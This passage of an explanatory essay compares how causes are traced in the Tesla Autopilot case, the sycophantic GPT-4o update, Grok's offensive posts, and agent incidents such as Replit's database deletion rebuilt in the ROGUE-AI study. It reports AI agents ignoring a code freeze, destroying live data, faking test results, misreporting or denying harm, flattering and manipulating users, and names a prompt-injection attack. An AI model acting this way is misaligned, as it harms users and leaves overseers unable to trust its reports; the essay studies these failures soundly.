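These alleged faults contributed to the crash only through McGee's behaviour, which made the but-for test hard to apply. Nobody could rerun his journey without Autopilot. Moore and Cummings both conceded that his phone might have distracted him in any car, and Moore conceded that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other people do.

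Moore's best argument used the logs to consider what would have happened if each strikeout had suspended Autopilot for a week. McGee used Autopilot for at least 84% of his driving time, so he would probably have behaved better to avoid losing it. If he had not, he would probably have been under suspension on the day of the crash, driving himself and paying more attention. Tesla replied that suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether one would have been in force that evening. Bloom found Tesla's reply persuasive but held that experts need not be certain. The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor.

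This part of the case resembles diffuse harm more than the rest does. The crash took seconds, but according to the plaintiffs, McGee's complacency had built up over three months of commuting, which no crash recorder captures. The 23 strikeouts are good evidence that he was inattentive with Autopilot on. To show that Autopilot caused his inattention, the experts would also have needed to know how he drove without it.

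### Why the car did not brake

The plaintiffs' remaining design theory was that the car should have warned McGee or stopped by itself. This theory is the one that might involve a fault in the learned software, and the experts offered several incompatible explanations before the trial.

Tesla said the warning and braking systems were designed only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, so they had worked as intended when they did not respond to a stationary Tahoe seen from the side. It also argued that McGee had overridden them by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs disputed this, and both sides accepted that Autopilot had remained at least partly engaged. Moore thought the likely reasons the systems did not respond included the Tahoe's angle, the poor light and the car's speed. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently,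 because outsiders could not see how the systems depended on one another.

The repair would depend on which explanation was right. If Tesla was right about the design, its engineers would need to change what the brakes respond to. If the software failed because of the angle and the light, they might need to train it on more examples of vehicles seen from the side at night.

Cummings came closest to blaming the training. The manual indicated that Tesla labelled barriers for its computer vision system only on or near freeways and highways, and she inferred that Autopilot was effectively unable to detect obstacles elsewhere. The recovered data count against the simplest version of this explanation, because they show that the car detected the Tahoe. Yet according to Thadani and Siddiqui, the video shows the car planning a path straight through it. The failure therefore seems likely to have come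 between detecting the object and selecting a response, though the software's level of confidence in the detection could still have been the problem.

Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, drove a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo at a target to test whether any car of that year would have avoided the collision. Bloom excluded a set of daytime tests at 25 mph as too unlike the crash but admitted the night-time tests at about 60 mph. None of the test cars was a Tesla, and Harrington left their driver-assistance features off. The results could indicate whether Tesla had fallen behind its competitors, but not why McGee's car did nothing. A matched control would have replayed the recorded scene through the same version of Tesla's software, once as it happened and once with the accelerator released.

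### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67% responsible. These percentages divide responsibility and do not measure physical causes. If the plaintiffs were right, the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

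In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also complained that the evidence about missing data had turned the jury against the company. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect geofencing, driver-facing cameras or braking for hazards outside the lane. They add that such braking would have made cars stop for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind. The braking argument is serious, since a car that brakes for every object near the road would be dangerous. The groups' case is much weaker against the week-long suspension,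 which needed no new sensors and which Tesla later adopted.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. If it stands, they want the punitive award limited to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share of those damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

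### A recall of software

NHTSA had meanwhile looked for a pattern across many Autopilot crashes. According to the District Court's summary of its findings, drivers had repeatedly reacted late or not at all. This was true of every version of Tesla's hardware, so a single bad component was an unlikely explanation. The agency blamed a mismatch between the trust Autopilot invited by taking over much of the driving and its controls, which did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading.

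Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall, which it carried out by updating the cars' software. Under recall law, neither the company nor the agency had to explain why McGee's car had failed to brake. Cummings thought the new software would probably have prevented McGee's crash, because it would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot by then. But Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for, the other main safeguard the plaintiffs wanted.

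NHTSA then opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had been adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes since the recall. Fourteen of these were frontal crashes or involved a driver disengaging the system by accident. The recall did not end the crashes, but the count cannot show whether they became rarer without the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update. GM could test a replacement switch by measuring its torque, but Tesla's remedy works only if drivers pay more attention, so testing it requires evidence about how people drive with the new software.

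## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a model flaw traced to a training change

Before the Tesla trial, the experts could not agree on whether Autopilot's training had contributed to the crash. When a flaw appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI blamed it on training within days. An update to the model, then the default in ChatGPT, had made the chatbot excessively agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), relays an example in which ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea as genius. More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI.

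### The update and its withdrawal

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

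OpenAI usually tests small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one updated model. This update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT remembers about a user) and fresher data, among others. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

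### How ratings become a disposition

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If flattering answers score slightly higher on average, many small adjustments add up to a tendency to flatter, even if nobody told the model to do so. This tendency then appears in conversations that nobody rated.

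Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the size of the shift for an idealised form of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing answers score one point more than corrections and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If the original model almost never agreed, training would barely change how often it agrees.

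Similar arithmetic explains how a new signal can outweigh an old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, while users' ratings put the agreeing answer three points ahead. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the correction scores 0.6 points higher overall. If the primary signal's share falls to 70%, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own, but they show that changing the weights alone can change which answer scores higher.

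Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why people might reward flattery. A rater may find the agreeable answer more supportive, or may hold the same mistaken belief as the person who asked. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

The evidence on whether raters favour agreement is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, other things being equal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of such choices and found only a modest preference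 for agreement, often in cases where the user was right.

One of their comparisons, on false claims about moral or personal matters, does fit the conjecture. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

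Even a mild preference can matter once a model trains on it. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user pressed a wrong answer and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they had a model draft several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did, but from simulated users. A small model learned to manipulate those users, and the paper gives imperfect feedback as the root cause.

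### Why the checks before release missed it

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release tests tracked it. GM made a comparable mistake when it closed an inquiry into the Cobalt's key without measuring the torque.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the model did well in automated tests and users in a small trial liked it. The trial was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of users given the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was almost inevitable and could not show whether the ratings themselves were misleading.

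### What a comparison of versions can prove

The best evidence against the update is a comparison of the model before and after it. Anyone with access to both versions can give them the same prompts many times and count how often each one flatters the user. This is like Hood's comparison of the old Cobalt switch with the new one, but easier to repeat. OpenAI published no such counts, but the behaviour changed abruptly and the company found the earlier version more balanced, which leaves little doubt that the update was responsible.

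The update may have changed more than the weights. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt as a possible cause. OpenAI's emergency edit to the prompt on the Sunday night doesn't settle the question, because an instruction not to flatter can offset a fault in either the weights or the prompt. Running both sets of weights under both prompts would settle it. OpenAI did not report doing this either, but it reverted the model after editing the prompt, which suggests that its staff did not think the prompt was the whole problem.

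The comparison also shows only how the two versions differ. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already getting emails by March 2025 from users whose delusions ChatGPT had validated. If so, the April update strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had, and restoring the previous version reduced that tendency without removing it.

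Tracing the flattery to one change in the update takes more work. An engineer would have to retrain the model without the new ratings signal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the flattery went away. OpenAI reported no such runs in either account. It had tested the changes individually, but those tests did not measure sycophancy. If OpenAI kept the trial versions from those tests, measuring sycophancy in them would be an easier first step than retraining.

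Leaving out one change at a time might not be enough, because OpenAI suspected the combination. Three changes allow eight combinations, and there may have been more changes, since OpenAI listed these three only as examples. This method can also mislead if two of the changes were each sufficient, like the two merging fires.

An experiment on a small model shows what the missing proof would look like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model 40 times, in 20 pairs. The two models in each pair differed only in the instructions given to the AI judge that scored their answers. One set of instructions promoted a value such as supportiveness, and the other promoted its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained to promote the value was the more sycophantic one in all 20 pairs. These models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for the others.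 The researchers had chosen values likely to produce this result. When they picked 20 values at random, promoting the value increased sycophancy in some pairs and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore proves that a scoring rule can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The same approach works for training data. Goodfire studied a model that had begun complying with harmful requests after a round of training, removed the examples it suspected of causing this, and retrained the model. The harmful behaviour fell by 63%, which is good evidence that the removed examples caused much of the behaviour and that something else caused the rest.

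Memory is easier to test, at least in a finished model, because an engineer can delete the model's information about the user and run the question again. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in an artificial setting. When they put a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to the one in ChatGPT. This makes it more plausible than it was in 2025 that memory contributed to the problem, but it doesn't show what the April change to memory did.

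The ratings signal is still the most likely single cause, because it was new in that update and researchers understand how it could produce flattery. But OpenAI's explanation is a well-informed hypothesis, and the company described it in similar terms.

### Odd output with other sources

A chatbot's behaviour can change suddenly for reasons other than training. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. The company traced the posts to old instructions that an update on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

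xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, to look for the lines responsible. It identified three, which Willison (2025) reproduces. These instructed Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said the lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

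xAI also said, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Ablation cannot prove that. If the posts stop when the lines are gone, the lines are a but-for cause, but the weights may be another. Plenty of models could presumably be told to match a user's tone without praising Hitler. To clear the weights, xAI would have needed to give other models the same instructions and see whether they behaved as badly, and it reported no such test. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact article, concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably both played a role. She also notes that over the preceding weekend xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That makes two recent changes to separate.

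Anthropic's case from the same summer had nothing to do with training or instructions. In August and early September, users complained that its Claude models had got worse. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, writing for Anthropic, attributed this to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to how Anthropic spread its traffic.
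- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the system discard the likeliest next word.

Because the model's weights were fine throughout, an investigator who reran a prompt that had produced a bad answer on a healthy server would have got a good one, and might have dismissed the complaint as chance. Even on an affected server, the compiler fault could appear on one run of a prompt and not on the next. The three bugs also overlapped, so the reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September, and eight days later the company was describing three. Its standard tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its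 privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three product changes, including a new system prompt instruction to keep messages short. Engineers found the instruction by removing parts of the prompt and rerunning their tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. They reverted the prompt four days after it went live.

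An engineer can run this kind of test in an afternoon, whereas leaving out a training ingredient means training the model again. The test also has few good alternatives. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that explains odd behaviour by editing prompts and rerunning them. They gave AI agents tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked them to predict the results of the edits. These agents predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation.

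### The goblins: a fuller trace to training

OpenAI has since published a much more detailed trace of a less serious flaw. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose 175% after that launch.

The first useful clue was that most of the goblins appeared under one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers the model had written during training that mentioned goblins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the goblin answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

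The signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not by itself explain the goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without those instructions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's own answers went back into its training data, which made the words even more common.

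That trace is better than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI identified a particular signal, measured its bias and followed the behaviour through training. It still lacks a comparison with a training run that differs only in leaving out the signal. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data for later models, but those models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5.5 could not serve as a test because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

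The word "goblin" is also much easier to count than flattery, because a text search can find every use of it, while someone has to judge whether praise was deserved. Some attempts to find a cause in training fail. When Anthropic investigated biased reasoning in its models in 2026, it could not identify a single root cause.

### Withdrawing a version and recalling a car

OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, whereas GM was still adding cars to its recall seven weeks after the first report. ChatGPT users didn't have to bring anything in for repair, as owners of recalled cars do. A company can also withdraw an update before it knows what caused the problem. OpenAI could act on the Monday, four days before it published even an early assessment, because the previous version was available and people already knew how it behaved.

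The drawback is that a withdrawal removes everything in the update. GM replaced a single part, but OpenAI could not take out the flattery and keep the fresher data, so users lost any improvements along with the fault. Restoring the old version also removes most of the commercial pressure to find the exact cause, even though whatever caused the fault could go into the next update. The goblins returned in GPT-5.5 for roughly this reason.

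OpenAI also had none of the reporting duties that a carmaker has in a recall. It chose to publish its two accounts, and it decided what went into them.

Neither a recall nor a withdrawal undoes harm that has already happened. The harm from a flattering chatbot is diffuse, but there is reason to think it is real. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. This is evidence of general causation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o harmed any particular person in April 2025, which is the difficulty facing the families who have since sued OpenAI over the model's agreeableness.

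OpenAI was better placed than anyone to measure the average harm, because its A/B test had already divided people between the old model and the new one. It could have compared how the two groups fared. The measures it described were ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the flattering new model did well on those.

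## The Replit database deletion: testing a reported cause by rebuilding the incident

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Sixteen months later, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Mengxiao Wang and three colleagues at Texas A&M University, described a test of the reported cause. The researchers rebuilt the accident with and without the feature that reports had blamed, and ran current models on both versions. OpenAI never published a matched control like this for its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery.

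### The deletion

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app by "vibe coding", which means describing what he wanted and leaving the programming to the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his posts. They were enthusiastic until 18 July, when he reported that the agent was faking data and test results, and then that it had wiped his database. SaaStr says the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

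Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and says he warned it eleven times in capital letters. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show him each proposed change and wait for his permission. The agent wrote that a query had made the database look empty, and that it had "panicked" and run "npm run db:push", a command for pushing changes to a database.

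The agent's statement that it panicked deserves little weight, because a model's explanation of an action may not match what caused it. When Lemkin next asked whether he could get the data back, the agent replied that this was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that covered database changes. The app was a demo, but Lemkin wrote in posts reported by heise that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

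Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). So nobody disputed which system had acted, but it was harder to determine which part of it was at fault. SaaStr said the biggest issue was that Replit used one database for previewing the app, testing it and running the live site, which Lemkin's team had never imagined. According to TechTarget, Masad also said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. That might explain the false answer about the rollback, but it is a poor explanation for the deletion.

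Another possible cause is the model, which had acted against an explicit order. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, a public record of the case, includes a machine-made classification that lists "AI" as the main cause and puts the accident under lack of capability or robustness. The remedy is a more careful model if that classification is right, or a second database if SaaStr is right.

### Turning the report into an experiment

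Wang's team built a system called ROGUE-AI, which uses AI agents to turn a report of an accident into an experiment. It treats the report as a claim that some feature of the agent's surroundings, the hazard, made the harm more likely. The size of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed]

In a rebuilt incident, the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present. Comparing real companies that do and don't share a database would be less reliable, because those that share one may be careless in other ways too.

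In the Replit rebuild, the agent works on a demo app in a sealed-off copy of a programmer's computer. It is under a code freeze, set in its system prompt, when a user reports that the app's search for executives is broken. According to a file describing the project, previewing, testing and the live site all share one database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests to check its work, as a programmer normally would, wipes 1,206 fictional records. The matched control has the same freeze, bug and tests, except that the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

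The rebuild must pass several checks before any model is tested on it. A scripted reckless agent has to cause the harm in the first version and fail to cause it in the control. A program compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions, and a model judges whether ordinary work would lead an agent to the hazard. That model comes from a different company than the builder's. After each test session, a program inspects the database to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own report doesn't count, because such reports can be unreliable. In the wider study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

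The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The estimated effect is therefore about 50 percentage points.

The zero in the controls is unsurprising, because ROGUE-AI requires a control in which even a reckless agent does no harm. This comparison was therefore likely to show a difference, whereas Mark Hood might have found none when he measured the old and new ignition switches. The first number is the informative one, because nobody could have known in advance how often a current model, doing an ordinary repair under a freeze, would run tests that destroy live data.

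"About half" is also an average over five models, and the choice of model mattered a great deal, at least in this accident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in six sessions, and nothing in 60 more when the team repeated the test. The other four models together must therefore have wiped the data in more than half of their sessions.

### What the rebuild could not copy

Lemkin had apparently switched his agent from a more expensive model to Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the five models in the experiment. Wang's team also had no access to the system prompt Replit used at the time or to its logs of the nine days of conversation before the deletion. Where a report leaves out such details, ROGUE-AI uses neutral defaults.

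The agents in the rebuild also delete the data with a different command. They run tests, whereas Lemkin's agent reported pushing a change to the database. Tests are a plausible substitute, since The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database. Neither command would have deleted the live records if the agent had been working on a separate copy. But running a routine test without thinking about where the data is stored is a different mistake from deliberately altering a database that the agent believes is empty.

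The experiment also can't show what the ignored freeze contributed, because the freeze is in force in both versions. Testing that would require a third version, either without the freeze or with software enforcing it.

The scaffold also matters. ROGUE-AI runs every model in the same simple loop, which gives it the results of one action and prompts it for the next. To test whether real products behave the same way, the team ran ten rebuilds of destructive accidents in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the Replit rebuild, both products asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither wiped anything in three sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wiped the data in one of three sessions in the simple loop, but a difference of one session is too small to credit Claude Code with the improvement.

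In the other nine rebuilds, the products did exactly as much harm as the simple loop. All of it came from one accident, in which an agent tidying up files stored online copies the empty placeholders left on the computer and then deletes the originals. Both products did this in every session.

The experiment supports general causation, meaning that a shared database can lead to this kind of loss when an agent does ordinary work. The evidence that it caused Lemkin's loss comes from July 2025, and is mainly Masad's confirmation that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database. This evidence is strong on the database's role, since the agent could not have wiped live records from a separate copy, but much weaker on why the agent acted as it did.

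### The same test on 96 incidents

The Replit case is one of 253 incidents that ROGUE-AI's agents collected, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents checked each record against the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. One was a headline attributing the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, when the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

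The system built 108 replications of 96 incidents in which an agent's own choice had led to the harm, including part of the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek went through each version three times. Depending on the model, they caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The team called a claim supported if the difference between the two versions was larger than chance would plausibly explain, after correcting for the number of claims tested. Thirty-two replications met this standard. In another 23, the models did some harm, but too rarely to meet it. In 51 they did none, and the last two had no usable control. A model that does no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true rate of harm as high as 20%, so none of those 51 results proves much on its own.

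ROGUE-AI reports reproducing 89% of the 108 accidents, but that figure includes a second round. Current models repeated 57 at the first attempt, which is the more cautious figure. The team then gave the 51 failures to older and weaker models, which repeated 23 of them with no change to the rebuild. Another 16 succeeded after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a detail of the product that the report had left out. Continuing to search until harm appears raises the number of successes. The team limited the kinds of change it allowed and made each one to the controls as well, which keeps the comparison between the two versions fair but doesn't correct the count.

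Twelve replications never worked. In one, a rebuild of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the requests hidden in the email as attacks and refused them. Seven others involved destructive commands or cloud servers, and their reports gave the command but little of what had led up to it. Wang's team rightly does not treat these as false reports, because a rebuild can fail for lack of context.

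Of 72 incidents that caused harm outside a laboratory or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data. Lemkin's case is typical, since he lost data and no attacker was involved.

### Finding the cause of a single harmful step

A matched control can show that a hazard matters without showing why an agent ran into it. To find out why, the researchers took 208 sessions that had ended in harm and rewound each to the first harmful step. The same model chose that step again five times with nothing changed, and five times under each of several edits. An edit might remove the pressure from the user's request or add a warning about the hazard. The researchers counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

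| Edit that at least halved the harm | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| Removing the request for the harmful step, or the pressure behind it | 63 |
| Warning of the hazard, whether early or just before the step | 53 |
| Repeating the rule in the user's own message | 32 |
| Removing text from a third party who was not an attacker | 21 |
| Warning early, though a warning just before the step did not help enough | 19 |
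| Removing an attacker's text | 13 |
| Warning just before the step, though an early one did not help enough | 6 |

The rows add up to 207, but only 118 sessions had a cause of any of these kinds. In 62 of them, more than one edit worked, so those accidents had several but-for causes.

In 42 of the other 90 sessions, the model repeated the harm at least four times out of five, and no edit halved the rate of harm, not even a warning placed just before the step. These 42 sessions, 37 of them from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are the study's clearest signs of a fault in the weights. In another 14, the model seldom repeated the harm, and the remaining 34 fit none of these descriptions. Some of the 34 may well have had a cause that the test missed, because its statistical standard is so strict that a fall from five harmful choices to one would not pass.

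The first two rows don't settle whether the user and the surroundings were to blame. If a warning prevents a deletion, the agent without the warning may have had no way of knowing about the danger, or it may have had the facts and failed to draw the obvious conclusion. In the Replit rebuild, the project's own files mentioned the shared database. The team examined 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but in none of the 164 had it named the danger before acting.

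Another experiment separates the two possibilities better. The team took accidents that each model repeated often and added notes to the information the agent received throughout the session. When the note stated only the relevant fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did harm in 58% of sessions. When the note also stated the consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database, the model did harm in one session out of 40. The model could avoid the danger when told about it, but it often failed to infer the danger from the fact alone. That is a weakness of the model, even though changing its surroundings can prevent the harm.

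### Why a 2% share of the variance does not clear the models

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* concludes that whether an accident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task, not on the model. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variance in harm rates (how widely the rates are spread around their average), while differences between models account for only 2%.

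The 2% figure is useful to a company choosing among these five models, which will probably gain more, on average, from repairing the surroundings than from switching models. But it is misleading about what caused the harm. Variance measures differences, and a disposition that all five models share produces no difference between them, however much harm it does. If NHTSA had compared 2005 Cobalts only with one another, the weak switch would have explained none of the variation in their crashes, because every car had one.

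An invented example with two models and one hazard makes the problem clearer. The figures are the chance that an agent wipes the database:

| | Shared database | Separate database |
|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 50% | 0% |
| Careful model | 5% | 0% |

Suppose researchers test five careless models with both kinds of database, and the rate of harm differs only between databases. The database then accounts for all of the variance and the models for none, even though a careful model would have prevented nine-tenths of the harm.

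Now suppose they test careless and careful models in equal numbers. The models' share of the variance jumps to about 29%, the database's falls to about 43%, and the rest comes from the combination of the two. The shares change because the mix of models in the sample changed, even though the careless model is exactly as dangerous as before.

Biologists have argued about this for decades in the study of heredity. *Diversity and its causes* recounts how the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to inferring causes from shares of variance, because the split between genes and environment depends on which genes and environments happen to be in the population. *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives an example in which a gene and an exposure have an effect only in people who have both. The two are equally necessary, but if the gene has a frequency of 0.3 and the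 exposure 0.7, the rarer gene contributes 2.56% of the variance in the outcome and the exposure 0.47%, a more than fivefold difference.

ROGUE-AI's results show that models matter more than their 2% share of the variance suggests. The 23 accidents that only older or weaker models repeated include one in which an agent sent away $441,000 from a digital wallet. The models' share would very likely have been larger if the team had included those older or weaker models in its main sample. Including newer, safer models would also raise it. The researchers later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the replications, and it did harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models on the same set. It also avoided five accidents that at least four of those models had repeated.

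The 75% figure is also open to doubt, because it measures differences between replications, and each replication reflects its builder's choices as well as the original accident. When a second AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the first versions, the two sets agreed in only six cases on whether the accident repeated. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since each version ran only a few times, but some of the environment's apparent influence may come from the builder's choices.

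### When the shares add up to more than the harm

The amount of harm each repair would prevent is a more direct measure than the variance, but these amounts can add up to more than the total harm. In the invented example, giving the careless model a separate database lowers the chance of a wipe from 50% to 0%, a reduction of 50 percentage points. Keeping the shared database and switching to the careful model lowers it from 50% to 5%, a reduction of 45 points. The two reductions add up to 95 points, although the chance of a wipe was only 50% to begin with.

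Both calculations are correct. Most of the wipes needed both the shared database and the careless model, so fixing either one would have prevented them, and adding the two results counts those wipes twice. Both can still be causes under the but-for test, which doesn't require dividing the harm between them. The double counting becomes a problem when someone wants to assign each cause a percentage of the harm, as an insurer might when two companies share a loss.

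Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. As *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out, the fractions of cancer attributed to separate exposures can add up to more than 100%. One solution is to remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the further reduction in disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust is credited with the remaining 10 points. The shares then add up to the correct total, but this method attributes all the cases that needed both causes to whichever is removed first.

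The epidemiologists Eide and Gefeller therefore proposed averaging over every possible order. Game theorists know the same calculation as the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the people who took part. With two causes there are only two orders:

| Order of repair | Points credited to the database | Points credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
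| Separate the database, then change the model | 50 | 0 |
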